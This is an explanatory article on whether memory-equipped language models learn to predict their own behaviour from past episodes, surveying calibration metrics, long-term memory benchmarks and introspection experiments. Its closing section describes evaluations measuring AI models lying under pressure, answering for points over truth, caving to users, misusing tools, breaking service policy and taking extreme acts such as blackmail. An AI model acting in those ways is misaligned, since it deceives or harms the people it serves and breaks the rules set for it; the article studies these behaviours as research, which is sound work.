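# Separating what a language model learns about itself from experience and what it already had from training

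## What would count as a model learning about itself from experience?

A large language model generates text from billions of numerical weights. Training sets those weights, and they stay fixed in ordinary use. On its own, the model keeps nothing from one call to the next. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a function whose output depends only on its input. Developers therefore add a store that carries information between sessions, creating a memory-equipped model. The store may include a record of what the model did in past episodes and how those episodes turned out. The model may use that record to forecast its own behaviour more accurately. The improvement alone does not show that the model learned anything about itself, because training also gives it beliefs about how AI systems behave, and those beliefs can produce an accurate forecast.

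Suppose an office assistant built on a language model has tried to reconcile eleven pairs of invoice spreadsheets and failed each time. A user uploads a twelfth pair and asks whether the assistant will manage it. The assistant says it probably won't, tries anyway, and fails. Its prediction was right, but several quite different processes could have produced it.

### Where the eleven failures are kept

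If all the attempts happened in one long session, they may still be in the context window, the text that the model takes as input for its next answer. If they happened last week, they are gone unless something saved them. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) classifies saved memory by the form it is stored in. The most common form is readable text. The assistant might have written itself a note ("invoice reconciliation: 0 of 11"), or the system might keep full transcripts, search them when a similar request arrives, and paste the relevant ones into the context window. A developer could also train the model further on the failures, which would store them in the weights. Or the system could keep them as latent memory, which consists of vectors inside the model's computation that nobody can read as text.

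A transcript that the search step misses can't affect the forecast, however complete the archive is. When the model is trained further on its failures, their effect on the weights is mixed with the effects of earlier training, so a researcher needs a copy of the weights from before the extra training to find out what the failures added.

"The model" here means the weights and the memory together, since that is the system that will attempt the twelfth pair. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) reports that notes on past failures can repair those same failures, so a forecast that is right for the whole system can be wrong for the weights alone. The weights also affect whether the forecast is right. Yoshizawa and Kanai point out in *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) that a new model may use the same transferred memory differently.

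### Four sources of a correct forecast

The assistant's pessimism could come from general beliefs about AI systems. Training text often describes chatbots that get arithmetic wrong and lose track of rows, and a model can apply those descriptions to itself without knowing anything specific about itself. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, concluded that most self-description in language models works this way. Across nine behavioural tests, they asked twelve models the same questions about "you" and about "capable AI agents in general". When the models could see the exact test items, their answers about AI agents in general predicted their behaviour about as well as their answers about themselves.

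A narrower source is training data about the model's own family, such as release notes, bug reports and complaints about how an earlier version handled spreadsheets. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua et al., 2024) gives the example of a model that correctly reports being GPT-4o, most likely because its fine-tuning data or its prompt included the fact. A forecast from this source concerns the right model, so it could be more accurate than a forecast about AI systems in general. But it still relies on observations that others made before the assistant opened its first workbook.

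The assistant could also do the task internally and use the result, which Binder and colleagues call self-simulation. For example, a model asked whether its answer to a prompt would be an even number can compute the answer without writing it out, then report whether it is even. A model that reasons at length before replying can complete the whole task in its hidden reasoning. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) wanted forecasts made before any attempt, so they set the reasoning budget to zero for single-step coding tasks. Self-simulation can yield a real fact about this particular model, but it doesn't use the eleven failures.

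The assistant can also answer from its record, as when it finds eleven failures in its notes and infers a twelfth. Only an answer drawn from that record comes from experience.

In practice the sources mix, and a little arithmetic shows why the final forecast does not reveal the proportions. Treat the training prior, meaning whatever the model would predict from its weights with no record, as if it were a number of imaginary past attempts, *a* successes and *b* failures. After *s* successes in *n* real attempts, the standard Bayesian estimate of the chance of success is

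(*a* + *s*) / (*a* + *b* + *n*).

Suppose the prior is 80 per cent and carries the weight of ten attempts, so that *a* is 8 and *b* is 2. Eleven straight failures lower the forecast to 8/21, or 38 per cent. If the prior carried ten times as much weight, the same failures would lower it only to 80/111, or 72 per cent. If the prior were instead 5 per cent, with the weight of ten attempts, they would lower it to about 2 per cent. In that last case the forecast is excellent and the assistant may well cite the eleven failures as its reason, yet experience contributed almost nothing. The example doesn't assume that a language model actually does this calculation. Experience's contribution is the difference between the forecast with the record and the forecast without it, and measuring that difference requires an experiment.

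### Three claims about an improvement

Suppose researchers run that experiment over many tasks, and the assistant forecasts much better with its record than without. Three claims about this result are easy to confuse. The first is that memory caused the improvement. The second is that the improvement depends on this model's own history. The third and most demanding is that the model interprets its history better than an outsider would. That would be a form of privileged access, which means an advantage in predicting oneself that an outsider with the same information lacks.

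Memory can improve a model's forecasts for reasons unrelated to the model's own history. If all the workbooks came from an accounting package that corrupts its exports, any model would have failed on them, and another model's log would have improved the assistant's forecast as much as its own did. The assistant would have learned something true and useful about the files rather than about itself. A page of failures of any kind could also make the assistant less confident in general. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models and found that confidence exceeded accuracy on average, especially on hard tasks. A general drop in confidence would therefore improve many models' forecasts on hard work, no matter whose failures prompted it.

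The failures could instead come from the assistant. In this case, the workbooks are sound and other models reconcile them without trouble, but this assistant habitually reads 03/04 as 3 April where the ledger means 4 March. Its own log lowers its forecast of success to about the right level, while a log full of successes from a model without the habit would raise the forecast and make it less accurate. So the improvement depends on facts about this model. But it requires no privileged access, because a bookkeeper or a different language model with the same log would also see eleven failures in eleven tries and forecast a twelfth.

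Binder and colleagues discuss a very similar example, in which a model correctly reports that it is bad at three-digit multiplication. They do not count the report as introspection if the model had received many examples of negative feedback on such problems, "since another model could conclude the same thing". Their definition counts a report as introspection only if a stronger model, given the first model's training data and asked the same question, fails to report the same fact. The definition is designed to exclude knowledge that comes from a record.

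Blandfort and Pawar measured an improvement in models' predictions of their own behaviour that did not require privileged access. When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions barely correlated with their behaviour (0.04). When they also saw their own measured rates from other parts of the same test, the correlation rose to 0.19. But a fixed copy of Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst with the same history, reached 0.28. It was probably better at interpreting the history than the smaller models in the study, so general ability may explain part of its lead. Even so, any advantage the models had from private access to themselves was too small to offset that lead.

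The assistant would establish privileged access only if it made better predictions about the twelfth job than an equally capable outsider with the same log. It might do this by combining the log with a simulation of the job. A model with no record could also have privileged access if self-simulation alone gave it an advantage, so evidence of such access in a model without memory doesn't show whether a model can learn about itself from experience.

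One might object that knowledge available to any bystander is not self-knowledge. Psychologists have debated the human version of this question for decades. Daryl Bem's self-perception theory holds that people learn about their own attitudes partly as an observer would, by noticing what they do. For example, a person who is always eating brown bread concludes that they must like it. According to a formulation from Bem and McConnell that appears in Greenwald (1975), people infer attitudes from behaviour only to the extent that internal cues are "weak, ambiguous, or uninterpretable".

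That condition may often hold for language models. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a rate of behaviour across many situations exists only as a pattern in how the weights respond, and that no single pass of computation represents it. If so, the model has no internal cue to how often it misreads dates, and the log is the best evidence anyone has, including the model. On Bem's view, an assistant that works out its date problem from its own log has learned about itself, even though the bookkeeper could have done the same. This seems the right standard for self-knowledge gained from experience. Its accuracy must come from the record and must depend on facts about this model. The standard does not require privileged access, though finding it would be an interesting further result.

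Self-perception theory and its rival, dissonance theory, both predict that attitudes will shift to fit behaviour. Dissonance theory says that people change their attitudes to relieve the discomfort of inconsistency. Experimenters looked for a condition where the two theories' predictions differ. When people have their initial attitude fresh in mind, dissonance theory predicts more change and self-perception theory less. Greenwald doubted that such experiments could separate the theories cleanly. Forecasts from a training prior and forecasts from a record are similarly hard to tell apart whenever they agree.

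### Scoring a forecast

A self-prediction is a model's forecast of its own behaviour or success, scored against what it then does. Suppose the assistant forecasts its chance of success on ten new jobs and then attempts them all. The table gives its forecasts and two altered versions, one with every forecast lowered by 0.30 and one with every forecast set to 0.40.

| Job | Outcome | Forecast | Lowered by 0.30 | Flat |
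|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | success | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| B | success | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| C | failure | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| D | success | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| E | failure | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| F | failure | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| G | success | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| H | failure | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| I | failure | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| J | failure | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Mean forecast (actual rate 0.40) | | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
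| AUROC | | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | | 0.265 | 0.175 | 0.240 |

Calibration is how closely predicted rates match actual rates on average. The assistant expected to succeed on 70 per cent of the jobs and succeeded on 40 per cent, so it was overconfident by 0.30. Barkan and colleagues calculate overconfidence with the same subtraction. Expected calibration error is a finer measure. It groups forecasts of similar size and compares the average forecast with the success rate in each group, so overconfidence on some jobs doesn't cancel out underconfidence on others.

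Discrimination is how well the forecasts separate successes from failures. It is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. Four successes and six failures make 24 pairs. The success had the higher forecast in all but four of them (job D had a lower forecast than C, and G had a lower forecast than C, E and F), so AUROC is 20/24, or 0.83. Ties count half, and guessing gives 0.5. Researchers who study metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking, call the same property sensitivity, as in the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026).

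The altered columns show that improving one property need not improve the other. Lowering every forecast by 0.30 removes the overconfidence but leaves AUROC unchanged. The flat forecast also matches the actual success rate, but it is useless for choosing which jobs to attempt. The Brier score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. It mixes both properties, so the flat forecast scores better than the original, even though the original contains far more information about the individual jobs.

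A model that learns from its failures only to expect less of itself will become better calibrated but no better at discrimination, and it could have learned the same thing from almost anyone's failures. *REHEARSE* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports a result of this kind. It had four models play a 50-round quiz that scored their stated confidence, then placed a text replay of the rounds before new questions. When the models used step-by-step reasoning both with and without the replay, the replay cut average calibration error from 0.166 to 0.130, while AUROC, a measure of discrimination, fell slightly from 0.692 to 0.677. The models stated their confidence along with an answer, so these figures do not concern forecasts made in advance. A gain in discrimination is harder to get from general modesty, although a record that shows which jobs are hard for everybody could still produce one.

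Many behaviours are better measured as a rate than as a single outcome. Blandfort and Pawar divide each test into conditions. In a test of caving to pressure, for example, each condition is an exam subject, and its rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer when a user pushes back. They compute Pearson's correlation between predicted and measured rates across the conditions. Like AUROC, this correlation does not change when every prediction shifts by the same amount, so they also report the average signed error. Unlike AUROC, it depends on the spacing of the predictions as well as their order. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, warn that when researchers correlate people's confidence with their accuracy, people's habits in using the confidence scale can distort the result. Blandfort and Pawar's conclusions were the same when they used a correlation based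 only on rank order, so spacing does not explain their findings.

Sampling error limits all such scores. If the assistant attempts one kind of job twenty times and its true success rate is 40 per cent, the measured rate has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so even a perfect forecaster will often miss by that much. The noise ceiling is the best score such a forecaster could get. Blandfort and Pawar estimate one for every pairing of model and test, and drop those where behaviour is too noisy or too nearly constant to give a meaningful order. The spreadsheet assistant would have the same problem. With eleven failures and no successes, there are no pairs to compare, so AUROC is undefined and its forecasts on that kind of job can be scored only for calibration.

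## Do long-term memory benchmarks measure self-knowledge?

The best memory-equipped models now do well on standard tests of long-term memory. *From Memory Access to Evidence Sufficiency* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports 91.8 per cent accuracy on LongMemEval, a widely used set of questions about long chat histories. Such a score shows that a system can find and combine facts from its history, but it is poor evidence that the system could forecast its own behaviour. The questions in LongMemEval and the older LoCoMo benchmark are almost all about people, and none has the system's future behaviour as its answer.

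### Facts about people

*Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (Maharana, Lee and colleagues, 2024) introduces LoCoMo, a benchmark built from conversations between pairs of simulated people. A language model played each person, using a persona and a timeline of causally linked life events, and each pair chatted over up to 35 sessions. Human annotators then removed contradictions from the dialogues. The model under test reads a conversation as a third party and answers questions about it. Some questions need one fact, some need facts from several sessions, and others depend on dates or on commonsense and world knowledge. Adversarial questions have no answer in the conversation, so the model should decline to answer them. The benchmark scores answers with F1, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. In two other tasks, the model summarises the speakers'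 life events and continues a dialogue that includes images.

LoCoMo has had two releases of different sizes, so papers describe it differently. *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* (2026) gives 50 conversations of about 300 turns each. The first release had 50 conversations, averaging 9,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). *AMA* (2026) gives 10 conversations, averaging 27.2 sessions and about 16,600 tokens. Replying to a GitHub query from praeclarumjj3 (2024), *Evaluation Benchmark Details*, Maharana explained that the team later kept only the longest conversations, and that this smaller set, in a file called locomo10, was the annotated benchmark for the published version of the paper.

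Both of those 2026 papers also leave out LoCoMo's adversarial questions, which test whether a system recognises that the history holds no answer. These questions are the closest LoCoMo comes to testing whether a system knows its own limits.

*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tests memory of chats between a user and an assistant. Its 500 questions cover five abilities: extracting a fact, combining facts across sessions, keeping up with changes, reasoning about time, and abstaining when the history has no answer. The questions started from a list of 164 attributes, all describing the user, that range from coffee breaks to farm animals. Llama 3, an open model from Meta, drafted background stories from the attributes, and human experts filtered and rewrote the questions.

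In the chats, a simulated user usually mentions the key fact while asking for something else. For example, a request for help with car insurance reveals that the user has bought a car. Wu and colleagues hid these chats among unrelated ones, giving a history of about 115,000 tokens in the standard version and 1.5 million in the longer one. GPT-4o graded the answers and agreed with human experts more than 97 per cent of the time.

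The original scores are now mainly of historical interest. In August 2024, ChatGPT running GPT-4o correctly answered 58 per cent of 97 sampled questions after chats of only three to six sessions. The same model reached 92 per cent when it could read the whole history at once. In November 2026, Liu and colleagues compared six existing memory systems on LoCoMo and found accuracies from 29.6 to 85.3 per cent. Their own system added a further 6.2 points.

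These scores depend heavily on the combination of memory store, base model and judge. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026), the best memory system scored 58 per cent on LongMemEval with one base model and 66 per cent with another, both far below the 91.8 per cent that Liu and colleagues reached.

### What the assistant said

One of LongMemEval's seven question types covers information the assistant gave. This is the closest the benchmark comes to testing self-knowledge. Wu and colleagues mention such a question when they discuss dates: "Which restaurant did you recommend last weekend?"

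Suppose the assistant recommended a Thai restaurant last weekend. Any competent reader of the transcript will correctly answer a memory question about which restaurant it recommended. But last weekend's choice is only one sample of what the assistant might recommend next time. If it would name the Thai restaurant in six out of twenty fresh conversations, an assistant with perfect recall would get full marks on the memory question but be wrong fourteen times if it predicted the same choice in every conversation.

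The word "you" in the questions also may not refer to the model being tested. Llama 3 wrote the assistant's side of the simulated chats, and the filler came partly from public logs of other chatbots. When GPT-4o reports what it recommended, it is reporting what another model wrote. If it inferred its own habits from that history, it would be learning about the wrong model.

Wu and colleagues skipped these questions for ChatGPT and Coze, another commercial chatbot, because in 2024 neither retained anything the assistant had said. A memory system like that can store a good profile of the user without any record of the assistant's behaviour.

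*EMemBench* (2026) fixes the authorship problem by questioning an agent about a game it played itself, so "you" in the questions refers to the right system. Software logs the game and computes questions and answers from the log, and the agent answers from its own memory. But the questions are still about what happened, and an agent could recall every wrong turn it took in a maze without knowing whether it would take them again.

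### Websites and working methods

Other recent benchmarks test what an agent has learned from work. *LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) has 451 questions about customised web environments, including an online shop, a forum and the workplace platform ServiceNow. A memory system takes in as many as 500 step-by-step logs of agents working on these sites, about 115 million tokens in all. It then returns evidence for each question, and a fixed reader model uses that evidence to answer. The questions cover what pages contain, how actions change them, the steps in common tasks, recurring problems ("gotchas"), and false assumptions about the site.

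Wu and colleagues also gave leading models the questions with no history, and the best scored 14.1 per cent. With the strongest memory method, accuracy reached 72.5 per cent. The gap is hard to interpret exactly because the no-history test left out the false-premise questions. The team had also kept only questions that at least two of four leading models got wrong, which lowers the no-history score. In a closer comparison, with the same model and questions, GPT-5.4-mini scored 4.5 per cent with no history and 86.3 per cent when it received the relevant excerpts with notes, so nearly all of its accuracy came from the history.

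This is good evidence that memory caused the improvement, but the reader learned how the websites work. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini produced the logs, and a different model can use them to answer the questions, which would make little sense if the questions were about the reader.

The gotcha questions come closest to measuring self-knowledge, because they often draw on failures. GPT-5.4-mini scored under 50 per cent on them even when it was given the evidence. As with the failed spreadsheets, though, repeated failures on a web form could come from the site or from the agent's own habits, and LongMemEval-V2 is concerned with the site's faults.

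*DyadMem* (Tao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) looks at how an agent should work with one user. It sorts memories into six types. Two describe the user, one holds shared events, and three describe the agent in relation to that user: its role and limits, its working procedures, and the decision rules it has learned from feedback. The benchmark has 61,210 questions about 3,065 series of conversations.

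When Tao and colleagues supplied the correct memories, the 20 models they tested answered between 78.7 and 96.3 per cent of the questions correctly. When the models had to build and search their own memory stores, average accuracy fell to 57.4 per cent for proprietary models and 47.7 per cent for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. On average, the models in each group stored less than a fifth of the entries that annotators had marked.

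The three agent-side types hold instructions and methods, although they sound like self-knowledge. Suppose the spreadsheet assistant's user has told it to confirm the date format before starting on any ledger. A DyadMem-style question would be what the assistant should do first with a new ledger, and the correct answer would be "confirm the date format." The assistant could give that answer every time and still skip the step in a third of its jobs. The skipped steps would not affect its score, because a judge model compares the answer with a reference text. A self-prediction question would be how often the assistant will skip the step.

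### Better work without a forecast

Some benchmarks do measure agents' later behaviour. *EvoMemBench* (2026) uses tasks that have checkable outcomes and on which memory could improve performance. *PAST-Bench* (2026) runs sequences of related tasks with the agent's saved state switched on and, in matched runs, off, so that researchers can attribute any gain to retained experience. This provides the measured behaviour and the comparison without memory that a self-prediction test would need. But the agent never has to forecast the result, and it may become much better at a task while remaining badly wrong about how good it is.

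*MemRL* (2026) describes a method for improving agents that attaches a learned value to each stored memory. These values are close to forecasts, since they correlate strongly with task success (0.861). Success rates rise from 21.5 per cent in the group with the lowest values to 88.1 per cent in the group with the highest. The values come from the agent's experience, but they are not the language model's own predictions, and a high value may only mean that the kind of task is easy.

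*HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026) lists requirements for memory systems in performance, efficiency, privacy, user control and security, and marks those that its tests do not yet cover. Accurate self-prediction is not among the requirements, tested or untested. The closest requirement is that a system should report faithfully what it has stored.

As of early December 2026, no benchmark appears to score how well an agent predicts its own behaviour from a record of its past episodes. Individual experiments have come closer, including the quiz replays in *REHEARSE*.

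### Rewriting a user-fact question

In an earlier session, the user mentioned to the spreadsheet assistant that dates in their ledger put the month first. A LongMemEval-style question might be "Which date format does my ledger use?" A self-prediction question would be "I have twenty new invoices with ambiguous dates. On how many will you read the day first?"

| | User-fact question | Self-prediction question |
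|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | A remark in an old session | A count made after the assistant processes the invoices |
| Useful history | What the user said | How the assistant read earlier dates, and which readings were wrong |
| Likely score with no history | Low, because the fact is private | Possibly high, because training covers common AI errors |
| Comparison reader | Not needed | An equally capable model with the same history |

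Nobody can write the answer to the new question in advance, so someone has to run the assistant on the invoices, using the same weights and memory that produced the forecast. The forecast and the invoices should go in separate sessions, because asking for the forecast might prompt the assistant to take more care. Suppose it reads the day first on 14 of the 20 invoices, or 70 per cent. Given the sampling error with so few invoices, a forecast of 75 per cent would be about as accurate as anyone could expect.

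The next step is to ask for the forecast again without the record. If the new forecast is 65 per cent, the error is 5 points with or without the record, so the record has brought no measurable gain. If it is 20 per cent, the record has cut the error from 50 points to 5. Benchmarks about invented users can often skip this comparison, because a model is unlikely to guess the facts. LongMemEval-V2 needed it because models may already have learned a good deal about online shops and ServiceNow. Self-prediction needs it even more, because the model has a prior about itself from training. A placebo record, matched to the real one in length and format but without the relevant information, would be a stricter baseline than an empty memory.

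The comparison reader is another model of similar ability, given the same record and asked to predict what the assistant will do. If it also predicts 75 per cent, the assistant has shown no privileged access on this question, though it may still have learned about itself from its record. A benchmark would also need many behaviours whose rates differ from model to model. Otherwise a model could score well by making the same sensible guess about AI systems in general each time.

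The old kind of question would still be useful for checking recall. Liu and colleagues found that the ReadAgent system gave its reader 99.9 per cent of the relevant sources but answered only 74.5 per cent of LoCoMo's questions correctly. A self-prediction test could therefore begin with a question about how many earlier dates the assistant misread. If the assistant gets that count right and still forecasts 20 per cent, it has read the record without applying it to itself. A wrong count means that the search or the reading failed, so little can be inferred from the forecast about what the assistant could have learned from the record.

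## How well do models predict themselves without any record?

A record should get credit only for the accuracy it adds to what the model could already do. Models have some self-knowledge without a record, but it is narrow. After special training, some can predict features of their next short answer better than other models can. The spreadsheet assistant instead has to forecast how often it will do something across many situations. When models are asked for forecasts like that, they mostly describe AI assistants in general.

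### Predicting a single short answer

Much later work responds to an experiment by Binder and colleagues. They asked a model to suppose it had received a certain prompt, such as the unfinished sentence "Near the summits of Mount", and to name the second character of the reply it would give. In a separate session, they gave the model the prompt itself and compared its reply with the prediction. They asked about a property of the reply because a model asked for the whole reply could ignore the word "suppose" and just answer the prompt. The model had to respond without first reasoning in writing.

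Before any special training, models predicted their own behaviour about as accurately as someone who always guesses the most common answer to that type of question. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model (trained it further) on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on datasets that the training had left out. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent.

That gain could have come from patterns in the examples, which any model could learn. To check, the researchers trained a second model on the same examples of the first model's behaviour. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself with 48.5 per cent accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama with 31.8 per cent. GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4 per cent accuracy, while Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6 per cent. Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain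 both gaps. More examples didn't help much either, since GPT-4o's predictions of Llama stopped improving after about 10,000.

In a further experiment, after GPT-4o had learned to predict itself, they changed its behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training included no new self-prediction questions. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 per cent. If the model had only memorised facts about itself, its predictions should have matched the old behaviour more often.

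The failures are at least as relevant to memory as the successes. The trained models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, the main character's name in a story, or the length of a reply. They also had no advantage over another model in predicting whether hints or follow-up questions such as "Are you sure?" would sway them. On this test, Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5 per cent accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5 per cent.

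Self-simulation would explain why longer responses are harder for a model to predict. For the mountain prompt, a model could compute "Fuji" internally and report the second letter, "u". A film review runs to hundreds of words, each depending on the ones before, and a model probably can't work them all out before it starts to write. An hour of work on a spreadsheet would be even harder to predict.

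### Would a near-twin do as well?

GPT-4o may imitate Llama poorly even after thousands of examples, because the two models differ in training data, design and much else. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, argued that a fair test must allow for how similar the two models are. Their 21 open models included near-twins, versions of one model trained from different random starting points. They measured each model's preference between two sentences by comparing the probabilities the model assigned to them, and by asking it which sentence was better English. If a model can consult its own probabilities, its stated answers should match those probabilities better than they match a near-twin's.

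Song and colleagues found no such advantage. A model's stated answers correlated with the probabilities of nearly identical models, and of other related ones, about as well as with its own. The correlation was significantly lower only for unrelated models, by 0.03, and no correlation on the test exceeded 0.25. Once the researchers adjusted for how similar each pair of models was, being the same model gave no extra benefit. They got the same result on four further word-prediction datasets.

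This weakens the case from Binder and colleagues but doesn't refute it. Song and colleagues studied models that had not been trained to predict themselves, asked about the probabilities of sentences and words, and acknowledge that larger closed models might do better. A more decisive experiment would repeat the cross-prediction test using a nearly identical model to predict the first model's behavior.

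Evidence from 2026 is mixed. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on four tasks without fine-tuning. In one, a model had to say immediately which side of an ethical dilemma it would choose after long reasoning. Models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021), but the comparison did not adjust for similarity between models. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's own explanations help to predict its behaviour more than explanations from other model families do, even when the other models are stronger. This comparison also left out nearly identical models, and it tested explanations of behaviour rather than forecasts.

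By contrast, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) applied the cross-training test to claims about how a model behaves in counterfactual experiments and found no advantage for self-prediction. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each learned from data about themselves and from data about the other, and each did as well at predicting the other as the other did at predicting itself. These are small models, but so far the results showing a self-prediction advantage have come mainly from short outputs and from comparisons with models that differ a good deal from the one being predicted.

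### What the critics mean by introspection

Some of the disagreement is about what should count as introspection. Earlier researchers had accepted a model's correct report of its temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are, as a simple case of introspection even when the model inferred it from a sentence it had just written. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) tested such reports by asking four models for "factual" or "crazy" sentences at many temperatures. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. The models were no better at judging their own temperature than another model's.

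The same paper proposes a stricter definition, under which a process counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than anything an outsider could do with the same amount of computation or less. A model that predicts its own one-word answer by simulating itself may not meet that standard, because an outsider who can run the model could get the word directly with about the same computation. Song, Lederman and colleagues nevertheless cite Binder and colleagues' result as evidence of privileged access.

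In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) grant that self-simulation involves privileged access, but argue that introspection also requires a model to represent its own internal state as a state. A model can compute "Fuji" and read off a letter without doing this. They add that fine-tuning experiments show which abilities training can create, but may reveal little about what models could do beforehand.

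Singh and colleagues tested models' reports of their present states. In an earlier experiment, models had learned to predict labels that researchers computed from the models' internal activity. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier that saw only the input predicted the labels equally well. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, had tried to rule out cues in the input by inserting the pattern for a concept directly into a model's activity. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time under the best settings. In Singh and colleagues' version of this test, two open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, often reported an inserted thought when only the prompt had pushed them towards a concept. The models may have been detecting something odd without identifying its source.

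A memory experiment can leave much of this dispute open. If a model can predict a short answer by simulating it, that accuracy exists before the model has any record, so it belongs in the baseline whether or not it counts as introspection.

### From single answers to rates

Blandfort and Pawar set a task much closer to the assistant's. Seven of their nine evaluations cover demographic bias, accuracy on exam questions, caving to a user who disagrees, choosing an answer for its points instead of its truth, lying under pressure, misuse of tools, and extreme acts such as blackmail. The other two use a simulated airline help desk to measure how often the model breaks booking policy and how often it hands the customer to a human. They tested nine models, running three leading ones both with and without reasoning and counting each version separately, for a total of twelve.

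The score is again the correlation between predicted and measured rates across an evaluation's conditions, such as exam subjects. Blandfort and Pawar used one set of conditions to choose the wording of their questions and wrote down what they expected to find. They then scored a second set, only once.

The noise ceiling on that correlation depends on how large the real differences between conditions are relative to sampling error. Suppose each measured rate comes from 20 trials, and a model's true rates of caving average 40 per cent, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across subjects. The real differences have a variance of 0.0225 and sampling adds about 0.011, so real differences make up 67 per cent of the variance in the measured rates. The ceiling is the square root of that share, or 0.82. If the standard deviation were only 5 points, the share would fall to 17 per cent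 and the ceiling to 0.42.

Blandfort and Pawar estimate these ceilings by simulating repeated measurements. They exclude any combination of model and evaluation with a ceiling below about 0.71, where noise outweighs real differences. They also exclude combinations in which the behaviour never occurred. For example, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 took none of the extreme actions in any of 24 conditions, so there was no order to predict. These exclusions left 93 of 108 combinations.

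| Source of the prediction | Mean correlation | Median share of noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation, asked about "you" | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Description of the situation, asked about AI agents in general | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Exact test items, asked about "you" | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Exact test items, asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Exact test items, average of other models' answers about themselves | 0.35 | 0.47 |
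| Average of other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 | 0.69 |

Direct self-prediction is close to useless when the models have only a description to go on. The form of the question accounts for some of this, since the correlation rose to 0.22 when the models instead chose which of two situations made the behaviour more likely. The models gave stable answers when asked repeatedly, so random variation isn't the problem. Blandfort and Pawar also tried a survey method for sensitive topics, in which the respondent says only how many items on a list apply, but it recovered nothing on the six smaller models.

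Seeing the exact items improves predictions a good deal, whether the question is about "you" or about AI agents in general. The question about "you" scored 0.03 lower than the general one, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.10 lower to 0.03 higher. Because the items address the model as "you", they could lead it to simulate itself even when the final question is about AI agents in general. To test this, Blandfort and Pawar rewrote everything except the items in the third person. In that version, run on the smaller models, the two questions scored 0.37 and 0.38.

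The last row of the table predicts a model's behaviour from the average behaviour of the other models, without asking any model for a forecast. When Llama 3.3 70B was asked how often it would cave on each exam subject, it said 0 per cent every time. When it was shown the exact questions, its forecasts correlated with its behaviour at 0.20, compared with 0.37 for the average of the other models. This method works only where models behave alike. Its correlation was 0.89 on answering for points but −0.09 on breaking the airline's policy, where the models' behaviour had much less in common.

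### Whose behaviour do the answers fit?

The 0.35 for other models' answers is weaker evidence against self-knowledge than it looks, because it comes from an average over several models. Averaging removes some of the random error in individual answers, and a single model's self-prediction doesn't have that benefit.

A fairer test compares one model's answers with the behaviour of every model. If GPT-5.5's answers contain self-knowledge, they should fit GPT-5.5 better than they fit Llama or DeepSeek. Blandfort and Pawar found that when models could see the exact items, their answers correlated at 0.27 with their own behaviour and at 0.25 with other models' behaviour. Two evaluations seemed to show larger gaps under the first set of conditions, but these did not reappear under the second.

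The small remaining advantage may come from the kind of self-simulation that Binder and colleagues proposed. In an earlier check on exam accuracy, Blandfort and Pawar showed models the exact questions and asked them to predict how another, named model would do. The predictions fitted the predicting model's own accuracy (0.28) better than the named model's (0.21). Reading a question apparently triggers some of the processing that would answer it, and this affects the forecast whichever model it is about. A forecast can therefore contain information about the model making it, even if that model doesn't treat it as information about itself.

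There is also weak evidence that models predict themselves using something beyond shared knowledge. After removing everything that the average behaviour of other models could predict, Blandfort and Pawar still found a partial correlation of 0.12 (interval 0.05 to 0.20) between item-informed self-predictions and behaviour. The interval excludes zero, but good reading of the items could produce this correlation without any self-knowledge. Direct self-report from a description added nothing detectable.

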